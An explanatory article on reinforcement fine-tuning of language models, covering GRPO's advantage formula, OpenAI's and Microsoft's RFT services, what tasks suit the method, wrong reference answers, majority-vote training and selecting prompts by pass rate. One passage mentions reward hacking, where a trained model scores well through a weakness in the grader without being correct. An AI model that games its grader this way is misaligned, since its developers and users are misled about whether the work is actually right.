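# Reinforcement fine-tuning: what a task needs and how answers are checked

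## What reinforcement fine-tuning is and who has offered it

Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) trains an existing language model further on one chosen task. The model writes several answers to each question in a training set, an automatic grader scores every answer, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Developers first used RFT mostly for mathematics and code, where a program can often check whether an answer is right. OpenAI launched a product under this name in December 2024 and also recommends it for tasks such as medical diagnosis and finding the relevant passages in case law. Researchers usually call this kind of training "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR).

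Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) combines two older ideas. Fine-tuning means adjusting the numerical weights of an already trained model, which costs far less than training a new one. Reinforcement learning is machine learning in which a system acts, receives a number as feedback, and shifts towards actions that earn higher numbers. In RFT, the action is writing an answer, and the grader provides the number, which is called the reward and is usually between 0 and 1. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because it serves as a rule for choosing outputs.

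### The training loop

One example is a puzzle in Microsoft's guide for its cloud customers, *Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) with Azure OpenAI o4-mini (Preview)*. The prompt asks the model to put arithmetic signs between the digits 1 to 9, in order, to make 100. The training file includes one solution alongside the prompt: 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 + 8 × 9.

The model answers the same prompt several times. A language model picks each token (a word or a piece of a word) partly at random, so the answers differ. Suppose that four attempts end like this:

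- 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 + 8 × 9, which makes 100
- 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 + 8 + 9, which makes 45
- 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 + 8 × 9, which makes 114
- 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 × 8 + 9, which makes 86

The grader gives the first answer a reward of 1 and the others 0. The training algorithm then changes the weights slightly to make the successful answer more probable for this prompt and the failures less probable. This process repeats for each prompt, and the run can go through the data more than once. OpenAI's developer guide, *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, describes the same cycle of sampling, grading and updating, which customers can stop at any checkpoint (a saved intermediate version of the model).

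The stored solution goes only to the grader, so the model is never shown how to solve the puzzle. The model produces its own reasoning before the answer, and the update strengthens or weakens both together. Training therefore depends heavily on the grader, and a careless one can make mistakes even on this small puzzle. The expression 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 × 8 + 9 also makes 100, so a grader that did the arithmetic would accept it, but one that only compared text with the stored solution would give it 0.

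How hard should each answer push on the weights? One widely used rule comes from group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024. GRPO compares the answers to one prompt, the group, with one another. If r_i is the reward of answer i, then its advantage A_i is

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

where both the mean and the standard deviation run over the rewards in the group. The four attempts above earned 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25, so the correct answer lies 0.75 above it and each wrong answer 0.25 below. The squared deviations are 0.5625 once and 0.0625 three times. Their average is 0.1875, and the square root of that, the standard deviation, is about 0.433. Dividing gives the correct answer an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong answer about −0.58. (Some software divides the sum of squares by three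 instead of four, which gives +1.5 and −0.5 and leaves the pattern the same.)

The update raises the log-probability of an answer's tokens in proportion to a positive advantage and lowers it in proportion to a negative one. When rewards can only be 0 or 1 and p is the share of correct answers in the group, a correct answer gets an advantage of +√((1 − p)/p) and a wrong one gets −√(p/(1 − p)). With one correct answer in four, these are the +1.73 and −0.58 above. With three correct in four, each correct answer gets +0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. So each answer with the rarer outcome, right or wrong, changes the model more, and a group in which every answer earns the same reward doesn't change it.

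In the basic version, the grader scores the answer as a whole, so every token in it shares the same advantage. If the model reaches the right number through a wrong argument, the update strengthens the wrong argument too. GRPO limits how far a single update can change the probability of a token, and it usually adds a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Its main saving over proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older standard method, is that it uses the group's average reward instead of training a second network to predict how much reward to expect.

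The numbers above are for the open recipe, and none of this establishes what OpenAI runs on its servers. OpenAI has described its method only as "policy-gradient updates", a term that covers GRPO, PPO and many other algorithms.

### How it differs from imitation and from preference tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, the more familiar kind, a developer supplies prompts with finished answers, and training makes the model more likely to reproduce those answers token by token. Each conversation in a supervised data file ends with the assistant message that the model should imitate, whereas in Microsoft's RFT format it ends with the user's message, and a separate field holds the reference answer for the grader.

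A supervised example for a hard problem needs a good worked answer, ideally in a style the model can absorb, whereas for RFT it can be enough to know the final answer, such as 42. In *OpenAI's Reinforcement Finetuning and RL for the masses*, a December 2024 post in the Interconnects newsletter, Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) described the difference as one between behaviour and performance: supervised tuning trains a model to match given completions, while RFT trains it to reach correct answers by any route.

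Lambert wrote that ordinary instruction tuning passes over the data once or twice, while RFT makes hundreds or thousands of passes over the same few examples. This is possible because each pass produces new answers to grade, whereas supervised training would only repeat the same text. Ai2's experiments sampled hundreds of thousands of answers from datasets of only a few thousand prompts, roughly a hundred answers per prompt. Lambert reported no overfitting, meaning that the model had not merely memorised its training questions. Microsoft, however, warns its customers that a finished model may have overfitted or may have learned to "reward hack", which means scoring well through a weakness in the grader without being correct.

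Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) is attractive because it can work with small datasets. OpenAI advises starting with between several dozen and a few hundred examples and sets a ceiling of 50,000. The expense comes mainly from sampling and grading answers. OpenAI says RFT jobs tend to take longer than other fine-tuning jobs, and Microsoft's guide allows for runs of up to 24 hours.

Preference tuning uses comparisons in which a person or a model marks the better of two answers to a prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on these pairs to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback first trains a separate reward model on the comparisons, then runs a loop much like the one above, using the reward model to score answers. Comparisons suit tone and helpfulness, where people can rank two answers without being able to say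 what the correct one would be. They are less suited to arithmetic. Of two wrong answers to the puzzle, 86 is nearer to 100 than 45 is, but a preference for it would teach the model very little about solving the puzzle.

### From a research recipe to a product

Ai2 released an open version of the method in November 2024, shortly before OpenAI's product came out. It was one stage in the training of Tülu 3, a family of openly documented language models, and Ai2's researchers called it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model was trained on prompts with checkable answers and received a fixed reward for a correct answer and none for a wrong one. Besides mathematics, the tasks included precise instruction following, where a program can check whether a reply obeys a stated constraint.

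OpenAI announced its reinforcement fine-tuning research programme in December 2024. It demonstrated the method with a biology example on o1-mini, a small model from its first line of reasoning models (models trained to write out a long chain of thought before they answer). In the Interconnects post, Lambert, who had worked on Tülu 3, called OpenAI's method and the Tülu 3 recipe "extremely similar" and said that the data format and the type of optimiser were identical. He was inferring this from a livestream, some screenshots and posts by OpenAI staff, and he admitted that the lack of detail left more questions than answers. The match in data format was easy to see, but the match in optimiser remains an educated guess, at least beyond the broad family of policy-gradient methods.

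John Allard, of OpenAI's fine-tuning team, wrote that customers would use the same algorithms and infrastructure that the company had used to make its o1 models. This is consistent with Lambert (2024), *The state of reasoning*, the slides of a talk given alongside the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. Lambert guessed that o1 was mostly "a lot of RL on verifiable outcomes", without the more elaborate search and self-play schemes that others suspected.

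He was surprised that OpenAI would let outside customers run reinforcement learning, because the technique had a reputation for crashing. A year earlier, he recalled, he had heard of large laboratories launching several copies of a run at once and keeping the ones that survived. Offering a public service on customers' own data implied that OpenAI had largely brought the crashes under control. He also speculated that OpenAI had a commercial motive, since customers would bring the checkable tasks from many fields that it lacked for training its next reasoning models.

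DeepSeek provided much stronger public evidence in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1. It trained a variant called R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to a base model, without first training it on supervised examples of reasoning. Simple rules rewarded correct answers and the required format. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. This was expensive, general training in reasoning, and a customer who tunes a model on three hundred insurance claims is unlikely to see a similar gain. But the training loop is the same, and DeepSeek published the algorithm and the model weights, which OpenAI had not done.

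Later in 2025 OpenAI opened RFT to customers beyond the research programme, for its reasoning model o4-mini. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, announced its own version at its Build conference that year and declared it generally available on 10 September. Muralidharan (2025), in *o4-mini Reinforcement Fine-tuning (RFT) Now Generally Available on Azure AI Foundry*, told customers they could start with just 100 samples and could now write their own grader in Python.

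### OpenAI's withdrawal, and what remains

OpenAI began to close the service within about a year of opening it. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one. On 2 July it also stopped accepting them from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. These limits applied to all of its self-serve fine-tuning, including supervised jobs, so they did not reflect a judgment about RFT in particular.

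For the remaining customers, OpenAI's retirement schedule, *Deprecations*, set the cutoff for new jobs at 6 January 2027 and still showed that date on 18 November 2026. OpenAI then brought the cutoff forward to 15 December 2026, according to Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026), which was published on 4 December and quotes OpenAI's notice of the change. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) gives the same cutoff. Both sources are secondary, but they agree and are more recent than the schedule that showed the January date.

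OpenAI's customers probably lost the use of RFT seven weeks before they formally lost the ability to create fine-tuning jobs. By mid-2026 OpenAI supported RFT only on o4-mini, which it had scheduled for shutdown on 23 October. TecAdmin reports that the shutdown went ahead that day, and consistent with this, o4-mini was gone from OpenAI's list of upcoming retirements by November. This assumes that OpenAI did not quietly add RFT support for another model.

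OpenAI also listed the fine-tuned versions of o4-mini that customers had already trained for shutdown on the same October day, in line with its policy of keeping a fine-tuned model running until it retires the base model. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown. For everyone else, a model tuned by RFT on this platform lasted about as long as o4-mini did, which matters to anyone considering spending months on a grader for a hosted model. Customers can, at least in principle, move their data and grader to another platform, but they can't move the tuned weights because OpenAI never gave them access to those.

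Microsoft, by contrast, expanded its RFT service in the first half of 2026. *Showing tag results for reinforcement fine-tuning*, an index of posts on Microsoft's developer blog, lists announcements of cheaper o4-mini training across more than twelve regions in April and RFT for GPT-5, a larger OpenAI model, in May. Microsoft's guide *reinforcement fine tuning*, as it stood in June, describes both models as generally available, but GPT-5 is by invitation only. The service pauses a job once training and grading have cost $5,000, and a customer who resumes it has no further spending limit. OpenAI's shutdowns apply to its own API, and Microsoft's Azure has a separate retirement schedule, so o4-mini's end at OpenAI does not settle whether Microsoft still trains it.

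Amazon also launched reinforcement fine-tuning on its Bedrock cloud service in December 2025. Tinker, a training service that Thinking Machines Lab opened in October 2025, runs reinforcement learning loops that researchers write themselves. Developers with their own hardware don't need a provider. Ai2 publishes the code behind Tülu 3 as Open Instruct, and the open libraries TRL and verl both implement GRPO. Developers who use these tools choose an open-weight model and keep the tuned weights, but they have to keep the reinforcement learning run stable themselves, which the hosted product appealed to developers by doing for them.

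### What a task needs

Whoever runs the training, the task has to be suitable. Lambert listed three requirements for RFT on a slide: training data with explicitly correct answers, a grader or answer-extraction program to verify the outputs, and a model that can sometimes generate a correct solution, even if the probability is low. If the model never generates one, there is "no signal for RL to learn from".

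This is a practitioner's summary from the week of OpenAI's announcement, and the slide includes no experiments to support it. Lambert's newsletter post has a separate list of three things that a customer had to submit to OpenAI's programme: training data, validation data and a grader configuration. The slide's list is more useful because it includes the condition that the model must already have some ability at the task, which an upload form cannot check.

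OpenAI gives its customers five conditions. The task should be unambiguous and "guess-proof", and the available graders must be able to score it. The model must already have some success at the task, and its scores before training must leave room to vary. Most of these conditions match Lambert's slide. The two agree almost word for word on the need for some initial success, and OpenAI says that a model with a 0% success rate cannot bootstrap to better performance.

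Because scores must vary, there is an upper limit on how well the model can already do the task, as well as Lambert's lower limit. A model that always earns the maximum score gives the algorithm as little to learn from as one that always fails. The same follows from the GRPO formula, since four rewards of 1 have no spread either.

Lambert's slide doesn't cover guessing, though it probably should. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that guesses blindly will be right once in four attempts on average. That produces the group worked through above, with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 and a strong push of +1.73 toward an answer that involved no reasoning. This happens even though the grader is correct and the model meets the requirement that it sometimes succeed. OpenAI suggests making lucky guesses rarer by splitting broad classes into narrower ones or by turning multiple choice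 into open answers. It only partly follows this advice in its own demonstration, where the model answers questions about a fictional company's security policy. Half of the reward depends on choosing between "yes", "no" and "needs review", which blind guessing gets right a third of the time. The other half is a second model's score for a written explanation, which is much harder to earn by luck.

OpenAI's explanation is also looser than Lambert's. He asks for explicitly correct answers, while OpenAI says a grader can encode accuracy, style, safety or any other metric, and scoring a paragraph of prose is less exact than checking a number. OpenAI still expects a form of correctness, which developers can test by giving qualified experts the same instructions and information as the model and seeing whether they independently reach the same answers. If they don't, OpenAI advises revising or reframing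 the task before training a model on it.

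## Tasks with explicit correct answers

Lambert's first requirement is training data with explicitly correct answers. This means that for every prompt, something other than the model must determine, before training starts, which answers are correct. A developer can meet this requirement for the digits puzzle by storing one solution and comparing answers with it, or by storing no solution and having a program check whether each answer's arithmetic comes to 100.

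One way to check an answer is to compare it with a stored reference answer, such as a number or a medical code. This suits tasks with one right answer or a few that a developer can list. Another way is to test whether the answer meets a condition, such as staying under 100 words or, for a program, compiling. Nobody has to write a reference answer in advance. Such conditions take little effort to check, but they are often too weak. For example, an empty program compiles, so developers usually add tests of what the program does, and those tests can also have faults.

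For many professional tasks, no calculation or compiler can determine the answer. For example, deciding whether an insurance policy excludes a claim takes judgment, so the reference answer has to come from people. That answer counts as correct only if other qualified people would have given the same one.

### Whether experts agree

The developer guide's test is whether experts independently agree. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* gives a simpler version, in which a task is too fuzzy if two careful people often disagree.

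Reading the total due from an invoice is clearly a task with an explicit correct answer. Two bookkeepers working independently will write down the same number, and if one makes a mistake, checking the invoice again will resolve it.

Diagnosis coding is a borderline case. Hospitals translate doctors' notes into codes from ICD-10, an international list of diseases, and OpenAI lists this among its use cases. Suppose a note mentions type 2 diabetes and chronic kidney disease. One coder might enter two unrelated codes, while another might enter the code for diabetes with kidney complications. Under American coding guidelines, coders assume a link unless the note rules one out, so those who follow the guidelines should agree, but those who rely on their own reading may not. The task becomes suitable once the instructions include the guidelines. OpenAI similarly recommends that domain experts agree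 on an explicit, hierarchical labelling scheme before anyone trains a model on it.

Writing the most persuasive opening for a fundraising letter fails the test. Experienced fundraisers would write different openings and would probably rank one another's differently too. A developer could check that the opening names the charity and stays under 60 words, but those conditions don't measure persuasion. (Rubrics, which break quality into separate criteria, are one attempt to grade such tasks.)

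The requirement that experts see only what the model sees is easy to overlook. If a medical coder chose a code after phoning the ward, the stored answer depends on a fact missing from the prompt, and the model can earn the reward only by guessing or memorising. OpenAI's own demonstration has this problem. As printed, its training prompts contain only a question, such as whether the company has a dedicated security team. The company's security policy appears only in the grader's instructions, so no expert could answer from the prompt alone. OpenAI offers the data only as an illustration, but a developer who copied the format would be training a model to memorise a policy missing from its prompts.

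Agreement among experts gives training a stable target, though experts can share a mistake. If two experts agree on 80% of cases and one of them supplies all the reference answers, a model that reasoned exactly like the other would earn an average reward of 0.8. Further training would push it towards the habits of the expert who supplied the answers. OpenAI suggests looking for tasks on which experts consistently agree and current models still struggle.

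### Lucky guesses and lopsided labels

Even when a task has clear answers, a model can learn very little from it if they are easy to guess. If a task has three labels and the model samples eight answers per group, random guesses will all be wrong with probability (2/3)^8, or about 4%. About 96% of groups will therefore contain at least one rewarded answer. With twenty labels, the probability rises to (19/20)^8, or about 66%, so only about 34% of groups will contain one.

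More labels also make each reward better evidence of reasoning. Suppose the model works out the right answer in 20% of attempts and guesses at random in the rest. With three labels, it guesses correctly in a further 27% of attempts, so only 43% of the rewarded answers come from reasoning. With twenty labels, correct guesses fall to 4% of attempts, and 83% of the rewarded answers come from reasoning.

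The chance of guessing the correct label depends on how many labels are plausible. The American version of ICD-10 has tens of thousands of codes, but only three may be plausible for a given clinical note, and a model that can narrow the list to those three has a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

Lopsided data makes guessing even easier. If 90% of the claims in a training set have the reference answer "approve", a model that always approves gets an average reward of 0.9, whatever the claims contain. It may also stop learning, because all the answers in a group then get the same reward, 1 on ordinary claims and 0 on the exceptions, and groups with identical rewards don't change the model. OpenAI advises balancing the labels or giving rare cases more weight. Of the six examples printed in its demonstration, four have the answer "yes" and none has the answer "no".

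Faulty reasoning can also produce a correct answer without any guessing. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is right. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that whether rewarding such an answer counts as an error depends on what the developer meant to reward. The reward is accurate if the aim was a correct final answer, but it is a false positive, meaning an undeserved reward, if the aim was valid reasoning. A varied training set gives some protection, because the same trick turns 13/39 into 1/9, which is wrong and earns no reward.

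### How many examples

OpenAI suggests starting with several dozen to a few hundred high-quality examples. It says that more data helps after that, partly because larger batches tend to make training more stable. In the Interconnects post, Lambert speculated that ten samples might be enough for a general improvement in a field that is very new to the model.

Experiments in mathematics suggest that training on only a few problems can improve a model's reasoning. *ReSI-Math* (2026) reviews several of these experiments, including one in which training on a single problem sometimes produced substantial gains in reasoning. *Resource-Efficient Reinforcement for Reasoning Large Language Models via Dynamic One-Shot Policy Refinement* (2026) compares training sets of different sizes on two mathematics benchmarks. Models reached similar accuracy with every set except the smallest, which had eight problems.

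*Single-Rollout Hidden-State Dynamics for Training-Free RLVR Data Selection* (2026) reports that results from one-example training are highly sensitive to which example researchers pick. *Beyond Variance* (2026) adds that with very few prompts, the updates also depend heavily on which answers the model samples.

A model can't learn much mathematics from a single problem, so these gains probably come from strengthening abilities it already had. That limits how far the results carry over. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used one from Alibaba's Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical. A dozen examples would be unlikely to cover a tax task that depends on 200 separate rules.

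Testing may need more examples than training does. With 50 test questions and accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so a real gain of 5 points could easily go unnoticed. With 1,000 questions, the most OpenAI accepts in a test file, the standard error falls to about 1.6 points.

### What early customers reported

Most of the public evidence on the professional tasks OpenAI had in mind comes from its customers' own reports. OpenAI sorted early uses into three kinds: turning instructions into working code, extracting facts into a fixed format, and applying complicated rules.

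The news site VentureBeat relayed three results from OpenAI's platform. Accordance AI reported a 39% improvement in accuracy on tax analysis, which involves applying rules. Harvey, a legal AI company, reported a 20% improvement in F1 score on extracting citations. The F1 score penalises both missed citations and wrongly included ones. Ambience Healthcare reported that its ICD-10 coding model scored 12 points above physicians on a test set labelled by an expert panel.

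Evidence on code is more limited. Techzine reports that Runloop trained a model to write code for the payment company Stripe's programming interface. It mentions "similar improvements" in this work and in scheduling and content moderation, but gives no figures for any of them.

All of these results are self-reported, and OpenAI had a commercial interest in publicizing good ones. The percentages are hard to interpret without the starting scores, since a 39% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 56% or from 60% to 83%. The accounts also don't show what supervised fine-tuning on the same data would have achieved.

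If Ambience's model beat the physicians by 12 points, the physicians scored at least 12 points below a perfect match with the panel. So individual doctors did not reliably choose the panel's codes, and the clear answers that RFT needs may have existed only because a panel produced them.

### When the reference answers are wrong

In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported that a model trained entirely on wrong answers to mathematics problems came within 5% of one trained on correct answers. If that were right, developers could worry much less about errors in their answer keys.

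*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) re-examined the same dataset. Its "wrong" labels were answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, that an automatic checker had rejected. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of them by hand and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but the dataset stored only one, and in other cases the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent form. They then rechecked the whole set using stronger models, an equivalence checker and manual samples, removed 16.4% of the labels, and kept 12,769 problems whose labels were confirmed to be wrong.

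The model that had produced those wrong answers was then trained with GRPO, once on the wrong labels and once on clean ones. Training on the wrong labels gave lower scores than training on clean ones, by 9.0 percentage points on MATH-500 (a standard set of 500 problems), 10.0 on AIME problems and 8.5 on AMC (an easier American competition). The model trained on wrong labels did no better than one rewarded only for putting a final answer in a box. Given several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer than the untrained model, by up to 6.1 points.

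Most real answer keys are only partly wrong, so the results for mixtures of correct and wrong labels matter more in practice. Average losses grew steadily from 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels to 9.8 points with 100%. The 1.5-point loss could be run-to-run variation, but the steady increase is harder to explain that way.

The model's own mistakes make especially harmful labels because it already tends to repeat them. Its average reward was 149% higher when trained on these wrong labels than on clean ones, so a developer watching the reward curve would have thought the bad run was going better. Rewards flipped at random do less damage, since the model can't learn to produce the errors. Changing the algorithm didn't help much. With half the labels wrong, five variants of GRPO, some designed for noisy rewards, still finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO trained on clean data.

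The same study also tests the effect of ordinary human errors, which are closer to what an RFT customer would face. Zhu and Kang took 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with the database queries that answer them. One author proposed corrections and another checked them, and they corrected 372 of the 600, or 62%. Five models with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher after training on the corrected examples than after training on the originals. The researchers scored them on a separately corrected test set, so faults in the test don't explain the gap.

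BIRD's error rate is unusually high, but other datasets have substantial error rates too. Gupta and Joshi cite errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a widely used set of programming exercises, and in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a collection of human judgments on steps in mathematical solutions. The only remedy they found for wrong reference answers was to check them again, which two people can do for a set of 300 examples.

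### Training without an answer key

Some researchers have tried to train models without reference answers by treating the model's most common answer as correct. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had the model answer each problem 64 times and gave a reward of 1 to answers that matched the most frequent one. The method needs short answers that a program can compare, so it doesn't extend easily to prose.

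In early results, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 rose from 12.9% to 40.2% after training on the competition's own problems without their answers. On MATH-500, its score rose from 46.7% to 83.4%, and its progress closely followed that of a model trained on the true answers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

At the start of the AIME run, only 37% of the majority labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. To see how this can happen, suppose the true answer is 10 and eight attempts give 7, 7, 12, 15, 20, 31, 33 and 50. The most common answer, 7, becomes the label, which is wrong. But the other six answers are also wrong, and they correctly earn 0 because they differ from the label, so three-quarters of the rewards are accurate.

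That figure makes the rewards look more reliable than they are, however, because it mostly reflects how many wrong answers there were to reject. In the example, both positive rewards went to wrong answers, and GRPO gives each of those answers an advantage of +1.73, against −0.58 for the rest. High reward accuracy therefore can't fully explain the gains. Gupta and Joshi also warn that Qwen2.5-Math's original training may have included both benchmarks, so the true size of the gains is unclear. Such exposure can't easily explain all of the gains, though, since Zuo and colleagues also raised the MATH-500 score of a Llama model, from Meta, from 48.6% to 63.7%.

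*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports training a small Qwen model on about 17,000 problems, using majority labels. At first the model matched or beat one trained on the true answers, but with longer training its accuracy fell while its agreement with the majority kept rising. Even with settings tuned for stability, it collapsed after around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

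Their explanation is that majority voting amplifies whatever answer the model already prefers. Each update makes the leading answer more common, so it wins the next vote by a larger margin. They prove that if the leading answer never changes and every update works as intended, its share approaches 100% whether or not it is correct. They saw a similar pattern when they trained on 25 problems one at a time, using the model's confidence instead of a vote. The model's top answer switched between wrong and right on only three of them.

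Training stayed stable for 600 steps on sets of 32 or 128 problems but degraded on sets of 512 or more. He and colleagues suggest that training on a few problems changes the model only locally. When they trained on 32 problems for which the majority answer was almost always wrong, accuracy on other competition problems still improved. Training seems to have made the model generally more likely to give the answer it already favoured, which helps wherever that answer is right. A team with a hundred unlabelled problems might therefore benefit from majority voting, but the method is unlikely to correct mistakes the model makes consistently.

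Average scores can hide the damage from majority-vote training. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of three models in which this training made 21.6% of problems unsolvable for the models and only 0.7% newly solvable, while average single-attempt accuracy stayed flat or rose.

A close vote can produce a bad label because a fresh sample of answers might reverse the result, as *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. A developer could avoid many of these bad labels by ignoring close votes. But a large majority can also reflect a systematic bias, according to *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and more votes from the same model won't reveal that bias.

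A little outside checking helps a great deal. In *JURY-RL* (2026), attempts that match the majority answer earn a reward only if Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, confirms that answer. In one comparison cited by Gupta and Joshi, this method averaged 35.40 across nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 for training on true answers. The method works only for problems that a person or model can translate faithfully into formal mathematics.

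In other cases, people can provide the correct answers. In another study in the survey, researchers obtained correct labels for 20% of the problems and used majority votes for the rest. Training collapsed when they chose the problems to label at random, but not when they chose them deliberately.

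## A model that sometimes solves the task

Lambert's third requirement, a model that already succeeds some of the time, follows from how GRPO compares answers. If eight attempts at a problem all earn 0, each reward equals the group's average, so every advantage is 0 and the rewards don't change the weights. The same happens if all eight are correct.

Any penalty for drifting from the starting model still applies to such groups. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes training on 190 mathematics problems, each of which a small Qwen model had solved in all 512 attempts or in none. The drift penalty dominated the updates, so training mostly kept the model near its starting point.

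### How often a group is informative

Let p be the model's pass rate on a prompt, meaning the share of its sampled answers that are correct, and let G be the number of answers in the group. If the attempts are independent, all of them are correct with probability p^G and all of them are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G. Both can't happen at once, so the chance of a mixed group, the only kind that is informative, is

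1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

If a prompt has a pass rate of 1% and the model gives eight answers, (1 − p)^G is 0.99^8, or about 0.92, and p^G is negligible, so only about 8% of groups are mixed. With 64 answers, 0.99^64 is about 0.53, so about 47% of groups are mixed. At a pass rate of 50%, about 99% of groups of eight are mixed. Swapping p and 1 − p leaves the formula unchanged, so a prompt that the model almost always solves is as uninformative as one that it almost never solves.

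| Pass rate | Mixed groups, 8 answers | 16 answers | 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 8% | 15% | 47% |
| 5% or 95% | 34% | 56% | 96% |
| 10% or 90% | 57% | 81% | over 99% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

Mixed groups also differ in how strongly they change the model. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with pass/fail rewards, the size of GRPO's update for a prompt scales with the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The proof covers the first update after sampling and leaves out the drift penalty. For k correct answers out of G, this standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G. One correct answer in eight gives 0.33, and four in eight gives the maximum of 0.5. A single success in eight therefore still has about two-thirds of the largest possible effect, and hard prompts lose training signal mainly through groups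 with no correct answers.

Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with a record of how often Llama-3.1-8B solved each one in 64 attempts. About 44% of prompts would produce no update at a given step with groups of eight, and 17% would still produce none with groups of 64. Llama failed every attempt on 4.0% of the problems and succeeded on every attempt on 7.2%. Bay and Yearick describe this 11.2% as uninformative at any group size, which is too strong because 64 failures don't prove that the true pass rate is zero. A model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average will fail 64 times in a row about 73% of the time.

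### Measuring pass rates before training

OpenAI strongly recommends evaluating the model on the task before training. The developer needs a pass rate for each prompt, because an average score can mislead. A model that always solves half the prompts and never solves the other half scores 50%, but no group of its answers to a single prompt will include both right and wrong ones.

Before training, the developer can sample perhaps 16 answers per prompt, using the same settings and grader that training will use. If a prompt's success rate is zero, some of the failures are worth reading, because the grader may have missed a correct answer in the text. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's handbook, lists the answer extractor and the format reward among the first things to check when reward stays at zero. The developer can then set aside prompts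 with a success rate of 0 or 1 and choose a group size for the rest.

If most of the remaining prompts have pass rates near 5%, about a third of groups of eight will be mixed, and raising that share to 90% takes 45 answers per group. Bay and Yearick use a stricter target, requiring the average update to reach 95% of the size it would have with a very large group. This takes 11 answers at a pass rate of 50% and 69 at 5%.

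However, larger groups don't produce more mixed groups from the same number of samples. For a prompt with a 1% pass rate, 512 answers split into 64 groups of eight would produce about five mixed groups on average, while eight groups of 64 would produce about four. Larger groups are useful mainly when each prompt will be used only a few times during training, because each use is more likely to produce a mixed group.

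Pass rates measured from a few samples are also unreliable. Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* on 1,023 mathematics problems, using a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. They checked whether repeated sampling identified the same hard prompts, defined as those with pass rates of 10% or less. They measured the overlap between two selections as the number of prompts in both divided by the number in either. With 8 to 16 answers per prompt, the overlap was only 0.63 to 0.73. They projected that reaching 0.90 would take 242 answers per prompt.

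Most developers don't need that much precision, since a prompt with a pass rate of 9% is about as useful as one with 11%. Wrongly discarding a prompt as impossible is a more serious mistake. Chakma and colleagues retested 218 prompts that an earlier study's selection rule had excluded for earning no reward during training, and 128 more attempts at each produced a correct answer to 116 of them. Postponing prompts with a measured pass rate of zero and testing them again later is therefore safer than deleting them.

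A few correct answers don't guarantee fast progress either. Chen and colleagues' earlier study labelled some prompts "unlearnable" because the model occasionally solved them but hardly improved. Chakma and colleagues found that the model did improve on these prompts, but only about a third as fast as on those labelled learnable. Chen and colleagues had suggested that correct answers to these prompts push the weights in less consistent directions. Part of the measured difference in consistency arose because hard prompts have fewer correct answers to average over, but some of it remained after accounting for this.

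### Selecting prompts during training

Pass rates change as the model learns, so a selection of prompts made at the start goes out of date. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an early and influential remedy called dynamic sampling. The system, built at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, samples 16 answers per prompt, discards every group whose answers are all correct or all wrong, and keeps drawing prompts until the batch is full of mixed groups.

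Yu and colleagues started from ordinary GRPO on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored 30% on AIME 2024, and added their changes one at a time. The last change, dynamic sampling, raised the score from 42% to 50%, the largest gain from any single change. In a separate comparison on a baseline setup, the model reached the same performance sooner with dynamic sampling than without it.

The discarded answers cost money. *Confucius3-Math* (2025), which describes a mathematics model for Chinese schools, reports generating three to nine times more samples per batch with this filter. Yu and colleagues found that the extra sampling didn't significantly lengthen training, because the model needed fewer steps and a few very long answers took up most of the generation time. But a developer who pays for every token still pays for the discarded answers. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025)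 calculates that getting both a success and a failure from one prompt takes 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 answers on average, where p is the pass rate. That is three answers at a pass rate of 50% and about 100 at 1%.

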